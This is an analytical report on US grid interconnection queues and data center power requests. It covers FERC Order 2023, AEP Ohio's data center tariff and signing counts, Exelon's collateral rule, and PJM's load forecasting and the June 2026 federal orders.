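- They charge study deposits that rise with the size of the plant. Pierce Atwood's *FERC Makes Meaningful Revisions to Interconnection Process with Order No. 2023* gives the scale as $35,000 plus $1,000 per megawatt for the smallest plants covered, $150,000 for middling ones and $250,000 above 200 megawatts. Further deposits follow as the project advances.
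- They require site control over 90 percent of the land when the developer applies, and all of it by the final engineering study. A developer with five requests for one plant now needs land for all five.
- They impose penalties for withdrawal that increase at each stage, so that a developer with doubts has a reason to leave early.

A developer can still leave without penalty if its costs jump, but at the last study stage the estimate for grid upgrades has to more than double. Clean-energy companies argued that this threshold was too high. A federal appeals court upheld it, along with the other contested parts of the order, in *Advanced Energy United, et al. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Cir. 2026).

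Penalties like these also affect serious developers. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Denies Complaint Against PJM's Transition Cycle No. 1 Process* (2026) describes two projects in PJM's queue whose upgrade costs rose by 75 and 58 percent after their owners' last chance to withdraw. The owners asked for their deposits back, and FERC refused.

FERC had also proposed that developers show they were ready to build by other means, such as a contract with a power buyer. It dropped this test after objections, which Advanced Energy United, a trade group that opposed the test, sets out in *Unpacking FERC Order No. 2023’s Implications for Interconnection Reform*. One was that the test did not match the order in which developers put projects together. Data center developers could make the same objection to requiring proof of a tenant, although that is the test most likely to expose several developers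 chasing the same customer.

### Entries and withdrawals since the order

The queue has shrunk from its peak of nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023. The table combines figures from Rand and colleagues for 2024, Zhang and Talley for 2025, and Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) for the first half of 2026.

| Period | New requests | Withdrawals | Queue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
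| 2024 | about 500 GW | over 700 GW | 2,290 GW |
| 2025 | 481 GW | 733 GW | 1,971 GW |
| First half of 2026 | 224 GW | 245 GW | 1,919 GW |

Zhang and Talley credit Order 2023 with much of the change, but its effect is hard to separate from other changes. California took no new requests in 2024, and PJM had stopped reviewing new ones in 2022 while it worked through its backlog. A 2025 tax law also set a July 2026 deadline for wind and solar developers to start construction if they wanted federal credits. Over 2025, solar capacity in the queue fell by 21 percent while gas capacity rose by 39 percent. Order 2023 applies to both, so it cannot explain the difference alone. The size of the 2024 withdrawals is also uncertain. Zhang and Talley estimate 440 to 590 gigawatts, well below Berkeley Lab's count.

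Texas could serve as a comparison, since FERC's order does not apply there. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, reports that the Texas queue grew from 245 to 421 gigawatts between 2023 and 2026, while California's halved and PJM's fell from 424 to 31. The order may not fully explain this difference, because the queues of MISO and its western neighbor SPP, which are both under the order, also grew, by 12 and 31 percent. Texas also has a data center boom that draws in new power plants.

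The time to withdrawal is better evidence. Projects that dropped out in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024. FERC wanted weak projects to leave earlier, and they seem to be doing so. Part of the drop may reflect the earlier clear-outs, which removed many old requests and left a younger queue.

PJM's reform, which FERC approved before Order 2023, filters projects in stages. In one group, 306 projects completed the first phase of studies, 216 the second and 130 the third, according to PJM's *Interconnection Study Statistics* (2026). More than half left before reaching an agreement, and seven withdrew in roughly the first six months after the agreement stage. The process was slow, and projects that withdrew had spent an average of 536 days in it.

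Developers have kept applying despite higher costs. When PJM reopened its queue under the new rules, 715 projects with more than 200 gigawatts of capacity qualified for study, although some of this reflected demand to connect that had built up while the queue was closed. It is unknown whether a larger share of these projects will be built, and Berkeley Lab considers it too early to judge the full effect of the reforms.

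### Applying the rate to data centers

Freed and Clements, a former Meta energy strategist and a former FERC commissioner, argue that data center requests are repeating the history of the power-plant queue. The resemblance is close in several respects. Both kinds of developer have used cheap requests to find out where the grid has room and compete for customers who will choose only one of them. Both queues are also far too large for every project to be built. At the end of 2024, the power-plant queue was nearly twice the size of the existing US fleet. Wiseman and McHale, in *Governing the Energy Bottleneck*, cite ten western utilities whose queues for new demand totaled 44,650 megawatts, almost equal to their combined peak demand.

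The completion rate for power plants depends on the ratio of requested capacity to demand. If developers request eight times as much capacity as customers want, the rate cannot exceed about 13 percent, no matter how capable the developers are. Nobody knows this ratio for data centers, which limits what the power-plant rate can predict about them.

Some differences between power plants and data centers suggest a lower completion rate for data centers. Many AI data centers could be built in any of a dozen states, while a wind farm needs a windy site, so a data center developer has more places to file duplicate requests. A raw load request is also often a weaker sign that a project will be built, because some utilities' totals include simple inquiries, which a power-plant queue would never record.

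However, connection costs should stop a smaller share of technology companies' data centers than of power plants. One of the two PJM projects that sought to leave without penalty faced an increase of about $300,000 per megawatt. The same increase would add less than 3 percent to the cost of the Joliet data center, which is roughly $11 million per megawatt. A technology company could absorb that, and deposits on the scale of Order 2023 would matter little to it for the same reason. Data centers also take less time to build than most large power plants, which leaves less time for a plan to collapse once the power is available. But if the grid upgrade takes five years, demand for AI computing could change before then.

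If developers completed 13 percent of the 1,066 gigawatts in Wood Mackenzie's total, they would build about 140 gigawatts of data centers. Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to about 28 percent of the requests. If developers complete 42 percent of that, as they did with signed power-plant agreements, the overall completion rate would be similar, at 12 percent. This is weak confirmation, because both calculations use completion rates from power plants.

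A 13 percent completion rate is probably a better first guess for formal data center requests than assuming that all or none will be built, but the range should be at least as wide as the 8 to 22 percent between New York and Texas. The pattern over time probably carries over to data centers better than the rate itself. Most requests fail, failures show up before completions, and a signed contract makes completion more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

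Measuring how many data-center requests are completed, instead of guessing, would require records that most utilities do not publish. Berkeley Lab could measure completion rates for power plants because their connection queues are public, though the withdrawal date is missing for about half of the withdrawn requests. For data centers, each utility would need to disclose when a request arrived, when the customer signed, and when the site was energized or the request lapsed. Freed and Clements suggest also disclosing who is behind each request, under a code name if necessary. If utilities shared the same codes, researchers could count a project filed in three states only once.

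## AEP Ohio's data center tariff

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, has screened data center requests using requirements much like those in Order 2023. Between July 2025 and early 2026, it asked the developers in its queue for proof of site control and a study fee, then for a signed contract lasting up to 12 years. It also published how many megawatts remained after each step, which utilities rarely do.

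About a fifth of the megawatts originally requested remained. AEP Ohio takes this as proof that most of the requests were speculative, but some developers with real plans may have left because they faced a long wait or disliked the terms.

### The moratorium and the queue

Central Ohio, around Columbus, depends on two main connections to the high-voltage backbone, according to PJM's *Reliability Analysis Report 2025 RTEP Window 1* (2026). In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers there because it had reached the limit of how much power it could bring in. The moratorium lasted 28 months. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (Prabhakar, 2025), a critical brief from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that AEP Ohio imposed the moratorium without prior approval from the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO).

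During the moratorium, AEP Ohio kept a queue of data center customers in the order they had contacted the company. The queue reached 50 customers and 30 gigawatts, roughly three times New York City's peak demand, as Tomich (2026) reports in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs of data centers?*. AEP Ohio's existing customers together have peaked at 8 to 10.5 gigawatts in recent years.

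In May 2024 AEP Ohio asked Ohio's utility regulator for a separate tariff (a schedule of prices and contract terms) for data centers. According to RTO Insider's *AEP Ohio Asks PUCO for Data Center-specific Tariffs*, the company was already citing 30 gigawatts of potential demand and wanted data centers to pay for 90 to 95 percent of their projected demand for ten years.

Two rival settlements followed in October 2024. Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data center arm, the Data Center Coalition and a manufacturers' group signed one. AEP Ohio signed the other with PUCO's staff, Walmart and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents households. According to the Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), the technology companies' version would have shifted more costs onto residential bills. On July 9, 2025, PUCO (2025) adopted AEP Ohio's version and ordered the company to lift the moratorium as soon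 as possible.

### What a developer has to sign

The tariff took effect two weeks later. According to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, it applies to new data centers and expansions of 25 megawatts or more. Smaller facilities at one location count together, so a developer cannot avoid the tariff by dividing a campus into 20-megawatt buildings.

A developer must have site control to get a load study. The study costs $10,000 for the smallest sites covered, $50,000 for sites of at least 50 but less than 100 megawatts, and $100,000 for sites of 100 megawatts or more.

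The service agreement is a much larger commitment. It covers a ramp-up period of up to four years, plus another eight years. During the ramp-up, the contracted capacity must be at least 50 percent of the final amount in the first year, 65 percent in the second, 80 percent in the third and 90 percent in the fourth.

The minimum bill is a share of contracted capacity that rises with the size of the site. It is about 60 percent just above the cut-off and 72.5 percent for a 50-megawatt site. It reaches 85 percent, the figure press reports usually give, at about 117 megawatts. A 500-megawatt data center would therefore pay for at least 425 megawatts every month after its ramp-up, even if the building were empty. The earlier minimum was 65 percent according to the law firm Vorys, or 60 percent according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association.

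The minimum covers only part of the electricity bill, because AEP Ohio owns no power plants and Ohio customers can choose their own energy supplier. The minimum adds little to the bill of a data center that runs steadily near its contracted capacity, since it would pay for that much anyway. It is expensive for a developer that asks for too much power, finds a tenant late or never builds.

Leaving early saves a customer almost nothing. It can leave only after five years at full capacity, and it must then pay an exit fee equal to three more years of minimum charges, which brings the total to the eight years it had already agreed to.

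Customers must also post collateral equal to half the minimum charges for the whole contract. With the slowest permitted ramp-up, that is more than five years of minimum charges at full capacity. A company is exempt if it has a credit rating of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. The requirement therefore falls mainly on land brokers and smaller developers. A rich technology company with several requests in the queue might post no collateral, although it would still owe the minimum bill at every site it signed for.

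A separate letter of agreement covers construction. If the customer cancels, or delays the project by more than 12 months, it must reimburse AEP Ohio for the full cost of the local connection work.

The tariff also makes it harder to profit from reselling capacity. A customer that wants to shrink its contract can ask AEP Ohio to assign up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center. Both parties must attest in writing that no money changed hands beyond the costs of the transfer, so selling the capacity at a markup would require a false statement to the utility.

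### The count after each step

Developers first had 45 days, until September 8, 2025, to request a load study and pay for it. AEP Ohio then carried out the studies, sent each developer its contracts and gave it 60 days to sign. Developers that missed the deadline lost their place and would have to start again.

AEP Ohio (2025) gave applicants the results of the studies in a November letter. It had received requests for 36 sites totaling 13,022.7 megawatts. In February 2026 it told the regulator that customers had signed agreements for 5,642 megawatts, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

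| Stage | Megawatts | Share of previous stage | Share of original interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest before the tariff | about 30,000 | – | 100% |
| Study requested and fee paid, September 2025 | 13,022.7 | 43% | 43% |
| Service agreement signed, by February 2026 | 5,642 | 43% | 19% |

The table leaves out 12,219 megawatts that data centers had signed for before the tariff took effect. Those customers never went through the four steps, and AEP Ohio exempted them from the new terms. Adding them brings the total under contract to 17,861 megawatts, only about a third of which went through the steps.

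The starting figure of 30,000 megawatts is the least reliable of the three. AEP Ohio had used this round number since at least May 2024, and it measures interest rather than formal applications. It may also cover a smaller area than the later figures. AEP Ohio's queue covered Central Ohio, but 3,215 of the 13,022.7 megawatts studied were elsewhere in its territory. If all 30,000 megawatts were in Central Ohio, they should be compared with the 9,807.7 megawatts studied there and the 4,842 that customers signed for. On that basis, about 33 percent of the original interest reached the study and 16 percent was signed for.

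The tariff filtered power requests quickly. AEP Ohio had a count of signed agreements less than seven months after it opened applications, but developers in Central Ohio had already waited through the 28-month moratorium.

### Late 2031, 2033 or 2030

AEP Ohio's engineers tested the requests by simulating the failure of each line and transformer, and then of two in succession, to see whether the rest of the grid would overload or lose voltage. They concluded that AEP Ohio could not reliably supply any of the 36 sites until PJM had added a major new transmission project. The dates in the November letter depended on each site's location and place in the queue.

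| Sites | Megawatts studied | Estimated start of service |
|---|---|---|
| Central Ohio, earlier in the queue | 5,454.5 | late 2031 |
| Central Ohio, later in the queue | 4,353.2 | 2033 |
| Outside Central Ohio | 3,215 | late 2031 |

New Project Media reports that the February letter, three months later, projected service by 2030 for the signed projects. The two letters probably differ because PJM chose a smaller transmission project than AEP Ohio had expected.

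The November dates were based on the assumption that PJM would choose proposal 570, which included a new 765-kilovolt line from Indiana to central Ohio. In its January report, PJM listed the full proposal at $2.78 billion with completion in 2031, and a smaller part of it at $1.10 billion with completion in 2030. In February, PJM's board approved a $1.1 billion central Ohio project from the same partnership, according to Utility Dive. The matching price suggests that PJM chose the smaller part, but the announcement by AEP (2026), AEP Ohio's parent company, gives no completion date.

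The drop in demand may also have helped. The 2033 estimate applied to sites that needed a second regional project. Customers in Central Ohio signed for 4,842 megawatts, less than the 5,454.5 megawatts that AEP Ohio had expected to serve after the first project. AEP Ohio had said it would move later applicants up if earlier ones did not sign. However, the 5,454.5-megawatt figure assumed the full $2.78 billion proposal, so the smaller version may not support as much.

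The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* reports AEP Ohio's statement that all of its contracted data centers should come online by 2035. A start in 2030 also fits that timeline, because a site that opened then with a four-year ramp-up would reach full capacity in 2034.

Developers had to accept or decline their contracts before the 2030 date was firm. AEP Ohio planned to send out the contracts in late November, so the 60 days would have ended in late January, before PJM's board voted. A developer that needed power in 2030 could have turned down a contract dated 2031, lost its place in the queue and learned a few weeks later that 2030 was possible.

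### Were the dropouts placeholders?

Zach Miller, who manages data center connections at AEP Ohio, told Tomich that the new rules separate real projects from "tire kickers." His claim is more convincing about the developers who left before the study than about those who left after it.

About 17,000 megawatts of requests had disappeared by September 2025, before AEP Ohio had given anyone the study results. The remaining sites averaged about 360 megawatts, and a site that size would cost roughly $4 billion at the cost per megawatt of the Joliet project in Illinois. A developer with land and a serious plan for such a site would not give it up over a $100,000 fee, but would be more likely to abandon a placeholder request.

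However, other things changed besides the fee. Developers without site control could not apply, and everyone could read the tariff before paying. Some may have skipped the study because they already knew they would not accept a 12-year contract. Others had been waiting since 2023 and may have built elsewhere.

Developers withdrew the other 7,400 megawatts of requests after they had secured land, paid the fee and received an estimated date and a contract. This group probably includes more real projects. A data center company that needs computers running in 2028 has little use for power in late 2031. The company also bears much of the risk of further delay, because the contract stays in force even if the grid is not ready on the estimated date, although the customer can ask the regulator to adjust the contract's length.

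The regional figures suggest that the wait was not the only reason customers left. Customers signed for 49 percent of the megawatts studied in Central Ohio, where almost half of the capacity had a 2033 date. Outside Central Ohio, where every site had a 2031 date, they signed for only 25 percent. If delay had been the main reason for leaving, the share signed should have been higher outside Central Ohio. But only four sites were outside Central Ohio, so one or two decisions could have produced the difference. Comparing signature rates for the 2031 and 2033 groups within Central Ohio would be a better test.

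Duplicate requests could account for part of both drops. A company that had applied in Ohio, Indiana and Texas for one data center might have kept its Ohio request through the cheap study and dropped it when it had to sign the expensive contract. That withdrawal would remove a false alarm for an inspectorate in Ohio, while the data center went ahead in another state. But if a company withdrew to generate its own power on the same land, an inspectorate that looked only at signed agreements would miss the project. To tell these cases apart, the inspectorate would have to track the sites and companies behind the withdrawn requests, and AEP Ohio's totals don't identify either.

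A signature would still have given useful warning. Customers signed about four years before the earliest expected service, compared with a median of 35 months for the power plants completed in 2024.

### The critics and AEP's replies

Technology companies had pushed for shorter contracts and a more flexible ramp-up. The Buckeye Institute's objection goes further, with Prabhakar citing economist Frank Ramsey's pricing rule, which recovers fixed costs mainly from the customers who respond least to price. Households cannot easily move, but a data center can go to Indiana or Virginia. In his view, the tariff puts the heaviest charges on the customers most likely to leave, and everyone who remains then pays more for the grid.

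The rule leaves out who caused the cost, the regulator's main concern. His Indiana example also weakens his case. AEP's subsidiary there has a similar tariff with an 80 percent minimum, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services signed settlement agreements for large projects in its territory. A difference of five percentage points seems too small to drive away many serious customers.

Prabhakar's warning about on-site generation is stronger. He writes that a gas turbine can start running in 12 to 18 months, while a grid connection can take four or five years. The grid figure comes from Berkeley Lab's study of power plants, not data centers, but AEP Ohio's estimate of late 2031 meant an even longer wait. He estimates that on-site power costs $67 to $112 per megawatt-hour, compared with $39 to $56 from a large gas plant, and argues that the minimum bill narrows the gap. For a data center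 that runs near capacity, the minimum should matter much less than the years of waiting for a grid connection.

The manufacturers' energy group challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court in November 2025. It argues that the tariff unlawfully discriminates against one industry and that AEP Ohio never gave the regulator concrete evidence of 30,000 megawatts of demand. Ryan Augsburger, president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, told The Marietta Times that the company had used that figure in the media but never as a forecast for planning. If he is right, the drop to 13,000 megawatts shows mainly that early inquiries are a poor measure of demand. The association also disputes the forecasts that AEP Ohio sends to PJM. It says in *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026) that the regulator's staff found data center demand counted more than once.

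AEP Ohio replies that it must serve every customer, and that other customers pay for the wires if a data center never arrives. Its president, Marc Reitter, says accurate estimates let the company match its investment to real demand. The company also told Utility Dive that collateral protects other customers if a data center fails to open or uses less power than planned. These replies support the purpose of the tariff but don't establish how firm the original 30,000 megawatts of requests were.

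The court does not appear to have ruled, and the tariff was still in the September 2026 tariff book from AEP Ohio (2026). In April 2026, PUCO approved a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers, according to WVXU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). In August, PUCO (2026) also required data centers to give 180 days' notice before returning to the utility's default electricity supply. The notice protects other customers from higher energy prices but would not reveal a planned site.

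### Whether the signed projects are being built

The completion rate for the 5,642 megawatts signed under the tariff is not yet known, because most of the sites will probably not have power before 2030. Customers had 30 days after signing to post collateral, so those who signed in late January may still have had time to do so when AEP Ohio reported the total on February 12.

The 12,219 megawatts signed earlier should provide evidence sooner, but few public figures are available. Prabhakar puts data center demand in all of Ohio at roughly 600 megawatts, citing articles from 2024 and 2025, and says that signed agreements could raise it to 3,700 megawatts by 2030. Both figures are far below what AEP Ohio alone has under contract. Some of the gap is normal because sites take years to reach full capacity, but it shows that a contract total is a poor measure of computers already running.

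There are signs that some of the demand is real. Koomey (2026), in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, compared electricity demand in four major Ohio utility areas from 2019 to 2026 and found significant growth only in AEP Ohio's. He has studied data center electricity use for years and doubts claims that demand is rising sharply everywhere. But total demand includes homes and factories, so it cannot be used to determine how many of the contracted data centers have opened.

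AEP's totals are also hard to reconcile. According to Utility Dive, the parent company reported about 15 gigawatts of large loads under agreement across all its PJM utilities, which is less than the nearly 18 gigawatts reported for Ohio alone. The company-wide figure may leave out data centers that are already connected, since T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026) describes the broader total as contracted additions.

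AEP also has less reason than an inspectorate to find out which signed projects will go ahead. According to a statement by the manufacturers, published by the Graphic Media Alliance, AEP's chief financial officer, Trevor Mihalik, told investors in 2025 that, with its contract protections, "it doesn't really matter to us financially" whether the load arrives. A utility can collect the minimum bill from an empty building, so an inspectorate would still have to check whether anyone was building the data center.

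## Exelon's collateral rule and the PJM load forecast

Exelon, which owns six utilities in Illinois and the Mid-Atlantic, has also begun asking data center developers for collateral. Between the end of 2025 and July 2026, the load it rated "high probability" fell from 18 gigawatts to about 11.

Exelon and AEP both report their expected new load to PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM combines many utilities' figures into one regional forecast. A speculative request that one utility fails to remove can therefore affect plans for the whole region, and a project that two utilities have accepted can count twice.

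### Exelon's agreements and group studies

Exelon's contract with developers, a transmission security agreement, requires them to meet credit obligations, commit to providing the utility a certain amount of revenue, and make payments if revenue falls short, according to Utility Dive. ComEd, Exelon's Chicago utility, proposed such agreements in June 2025 for customers of 50 megawatts or more, along with larger deposits, according to the news summary *Exelon Q2 2025 slides* (2025).

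ComEd also began studying requests in groups, with a set application window for each group, much as Order 2023 requires for power plants.

Exelon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing for investors dated July 30, lists the projects that remained:

| Category | Northern Illinois | Mid-Atlantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | about 9 GW | about 2 GW | about 11 GW |
| In current or future group studies | about 17 GW | about 8 GW | about 25 GW |

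Utility Dive and TechRadar report that the projects in or awaiting studies fell to 25 gigawatts from about 43, but the 43 was probably the total for Exelon's whole pipeline. TIKR's *What Exelon Corporation's Q2 Earnings Call Revealed About the Next PJM Auction*, a summary on an investment site, reports that the pipeline fell from 43 gigawatts to 36. The 36 is the sum of the two July categories, 11 and 25 gigawatts, and 43 is the sum of the earlier 18 gigawatts of high-probability load and the same 25. If 43 was the total, the amount under study hardly changed, and the whole pipeline shrank by 16 percent. TIKR is a weak source, since it wrongly claims that all 11 gigawatts have signed agreements, but its totals match the figures for the categories.

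The fall in high-probability load is better documented, although Exelon may have changed what it means by "high-probability." In July 2025, its management still applied the label to 16 gigawatts of projects in an unfinished study, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. A year later, Exelon used it for projects in advanced design or with a signed agreement. Some of the 7-gigawatt drop may therefore come from projects that lost the label but stayed in the queue.

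Jeanne Jones, Exelon's chief financial officer, told analysts that the company now screens out speculative projects. But developers had signed agreements and posted collateral for only about 4 of the 11 gigawatts. The other 7 qualified because Exelon considered their design far enough along. The collateral totaled about $1 billion, or roughly $250,000 per megawatt. At that rate, a developer would post $12.5 million for a 50-megawatt site. This is much more than ComEd's $1 million fee, but only about 2 percent of the construction cost if the site costs as much per megawatt as the Joliet project.

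Even signed agreements can drop out of Exelon's count. ComEd announced new agreements for more than 6.5 gigawatts in January 2026, but Exelon counted only about 4 gigawatts in July. The 1.8-gigawatt Joliet project probably explains part of the difference, since ComEd reported on July 24 that it had canceled that agreement. FERC later blocked the cancellation. If Exelon left Joliet out of its July figures and the developer goes ahead, anyone who relied on those figures would miss a very large data center.

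The remaining total is still far larger than existing data center demand. Exelon's chart of demand from data centers already running in northern Illinois has a scale that ends at 700 megawatts, and the 9 gigawatts of high-probability load there is about 13 times that.

Exelon kept its spending plan at $41.7 billion for 2026 to 2029. The plan probably never depended much on the projects Exelon removed, because no single project makes up more than about 3 percent of it and Exelon expects most of its further transmission opportunities in 2030 or later. The total therefore does little to help an outsider judge which data centers are real.

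### How a request enters PJM's forecast

PJM uses its forecast to decide how much generating capacity to buy in its auctions and which transmission lines the region needs. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Inflated Ohio Utility Load Forecasts Drive Electric Prices Higher* (2026) explains that utilities send PJM adjustments for large customers they think the standard forecast leaves out. The association represents factories that pay for the resulting grid investment, and it criticizes the process.

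PJM usually has no direct contact with the developer at this stage. Developers apply to the local utility, which has its own studies and requirements, and PJM then studies the wider grid, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

For a single facility, PJM's forecasting manual calls for evidence that the project is public, such as a press release or a regulatory filing, and for a signed letter of agreement or service agreement. The utility should already have added the load to its own financial forecast and accounted for any power the site will generate. PJM also asks for expected hourly demand and, if available, an independent analysis and a range of estimates.

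In *Load Growth* (2024), a set of slides for PJM, the Dayton-area utility AES Ohio named Amazon, for example, as the customer for a project opening on September 15, 2026. It expected the first phase to grow from 65 to 480 megawatts. These details would give PJM a good chance of recognizing the project if another utility submitted it too.

The manual has looser rules for growth across a whole industry. The utility mainly has to show that it changed its own financial forecast and that contracts support the near-term growth. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association warns that PJM could accept data centers under these rules without evidence for each site. The association also found no sign that AEP followed the rules for single facilities.

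PJM often makes only small changes to what utilities submit, according to the association. Exelon told investors that PJM had fully approved the additions it submitted in 2025. ComEd's latest request at the time was for 11 gigawatts by 2040, up 6 gigawatts from a year earlier. Exelon cut its high-probability load a few months later, but it is unclear whether the projects it removed were among those PJM had approved.

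### One project at two utilities

PJM does not appear to have had a routine way to match requests across utilities. In its June 2026 order, FERC asked whether PJM's tariff is adequate without a rule requiring applicants to disclose similar pending requests for the same customer, which suggests that PJM had no such rule.

Utilities check for double counting, but usually not the kind caused by duplicate requests. AEP told PJM in 2025 that it compared new loads with its economic forecasts to avoid counting the same growth twice. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PUCO Staff Validates OMA Findings* (2026), the staff of Ohio's utility regulator found double counting in AEP Ohio's forecast for setting transmission rates, not the one AEP sends to PJM. AEP Ohio later accepted corrected numbers. Neither AEP's comparison nor the staff's review would show that one company had requested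 power for the same data center in both Ohio and Pennsylvania.

PJM now plans to look for duplicates, require financial commitments for large loads expected soon, and add outside review, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PJM sells urgency. OMA says prove it*. To find duplicates, PJM would need the customer's name or a shared code from every utility. Even then, it would miss a second request made outside its 13 states.

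News From The States reports that state regulators will also be able to review the adjustments under guidance PJM released in January 2026. Pennsylvania had already passed a law in November 2025 requiring its regulator to validate the forecasts that utilities send to PJM. These reviews may catch weak evidence or an exaggerated total, but they are less likely to catch duplicates because each regulator oversees only the utilities in its own state.

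### The 2026 forecast

In August 2025, PJM's board cited a forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 of them. In January 2026, PJM published a new forecast that lowered the 2030 peak by 875 megawatts, less than 3 percent of the expected growth. FERC attributes the reduction to better forecasting methods. PJM expects its summer peak to grow by an average of 3.6 percent a year over the next decade, and by 5.3 percent a year in AEP's area, according to Columbus Free Press' *Data centers are breaking Ohio's grid*.

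The 875 megawatts are a net change in the whole forecast, so they don't show how much PJM discounted data center requests. PJM does not seem to publish a single completion rate for all of them. Any discount depends largely on what each utility removes before it submits its figures and on PJM's review.

The forecast soon looked too high. According to TechRadar, PJM's independent market monitor told federal regulators in September 2026 that customers had canceled or delayed 4,017 megawatts of forecast data center load, 42 percent of the growth that PJM had assumed. That implies total growth of about 9.6 gigawatts, so the monitor was probably looking at a shorter period than the forecast to 2030. Delayed projects may still open, so the share canceled by then was at most 42 percent.

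These errors cost money long before anyone knows which projects are real. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, the market monitor estimated that forecast data centers added $21.3 billion to the cost of generating capacity over three years, while existing data centers added $1.8 billion.

### AEP's 60 percent factor

AEP's 2024 submission shows how a utility can use its queue of power requests to forecast load. For the years up to 2029, AEP counted a project only if the customer had signed a letter of agreement and was at least negotiating a service agreement. These projects totaled 8.1 gigawatts across AEP's utilities in PJM, and customers had already signed service agreements for more than 7 gigawatts of that.

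AEP could not apply this rule to later years in Ohio and Indiana, where it lacked the transmission capacity to sign new contracts. AEP called this a "circular reference" because it could not sign up customers without new lines or add the lines without signed customers. It therefore included some unsigned load from 2030 onward.

The table shows AEP's calculation for Ohio in its *2024 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2024) and the version it gave PJM a year later in its *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025).

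| Step | October 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total queue | 35 GW | 38 GW |
| Requests that passed the filter | 11.2 GW with land control | 13.0 GW with a paid study |
| Factor from the tariff | 60% | 85% |
| Load in the forecast | 6.7 GW | 11.1 GW |

In 2024, the land test removed more than two-thirds of the queue, and the 60 percent factor removed another 4.5 gigawatts. AEP said the factor came from the minimum bills then in force in Ohio and Indiana.

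A minimum bill doesn't show how many data centers developers will complete, and it isn't a good estimate of how much power those data centers will use. AEP's records show that data centers use more than 80 percent of their peak demand on average, and that some of the largest use 95 percent.

The factor was still fairly close to the share of customers who signed. By February 2026, customers had signed for 5.6 gigawatts under the new tariff, half of the 11.2 gigawatts that had land control in 2024. The two groups may not match exactly, since some developers probably joined the queue or acquired land between those dates. If the factor was meant to account for sites using less than their full capacity, AEP made no allowance for customers who would leave.

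AEP also argued that its long queue protected the forecast, presumably because other customers could replace any who dropped out. This is reasonable for transmission planning, where engineers mainly need to know how much power an area will use. But an inspectorate would need to know which sites the data centers will occupy, and many of the requests behind a correct regional total could still be false alarms.

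AEP asked PJM to add 17.9 gigawatts by 2030, and nearly half of it (6.7 gigawatts in Ohio and 1.8 in Indiana) came from projects that had land but no contract. PJM's staff asked AEP to spread that load over three years to match the likely pace of transmission construction. This changed the timing of the demand but not the total.

### The manufacturers' objection

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association accuses AEP of using Ohio's new data center tariff to inflate its forecast by at least 3.3 gigawatts. The tariff raised the minimum bill for large sites to 85 percent, and AEP raised its forecasting factor to match. The old factor would have converted 13 gigawatts of study requests into a forecast of 7.8 gigawatts instead of 11.1.

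The association is right that a higher minimum bill doesn't mean that the same sites will use more power. But the 60 percent factor had no better basis, so the 3.3 gigawatts are the difference between two billing rules. As an estimate of what a working data center uses, 85 percent is closer to AEP's records than 60 percent is.

The association's other, more serious criticism is that AEP applied no discount for customers who would leave between the study and the contract. Customers accounting for more than half of the requested capacity did leave. With the same 85 percent factor, the capacity customers signed for would be about 4.8 gigawatts of load, so AEP's figure was about 6.3 gigawatts too high. This is nearly twice the overstatement the association claimed, although AEP did not have the signing results when it submitted the forecast.

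AEP Ohio told Utility Dive that it was updating its forecasts to include only load under signed contracts. By February 2026, its forecast reflected the 17.8 gigawatts it had under contract, according to News From The States. In September 2025, AEP had told PJM to expect an eventual 22.3 gigawatts of large additions in AEP Ohio's area.

Counting only signed contracts should remove many placeholders, but it also leaves out serious developers who cannot sign yet, a problem AEP described in 2024. During the moratorium in central Ohio, such a forecast would have shown no new projects there, even though some developers in the queue were serious enough to sign once they could.

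### The federal orders of June 2026

On October 23, 2025, the Energy Department directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts. FERC took up the proposal in docket RM26-4. According to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, the proposal included standard study deposits and would have made large loads pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Many companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, told FERC that clearer costs, proof of readiness or penalties would deter speculative and duplicate requests.

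FERC did not issue a national rule. On June 18, 2026, it instead sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators under its authority, telling them to justify their current tariffs or propose changes. In the order to PJM, FERC made a preliminary finding that the tariff appeared unjust and unreasonable, partly because it lacked clear rules for studying large loads. FERC was also concerned that the tariff failed to deter speculative and duplicate requests. FERC asked PJM to explain why it should not have:

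- a non-refundable application fee;
- readiness requirements, such as project milestones or financial commitments, that increase as the study advances;
- a duty to tell PJM about any substantially similar pending request for the same large customer.

FERC suggested applying these rules to sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect above 69 kilovolts. It did not set the fee, but it had approved one in January for SPP, PJM's counterpart in the central United States. SPP charges a nonrefundable $10,000 and takes a $100,000 deposit for the main study. FERC concluded that the deposits would discourage speculative requests. At the Joliet rate, however, the two payments total only about 0.02 percent of the cost of a 50-megawatt data center.

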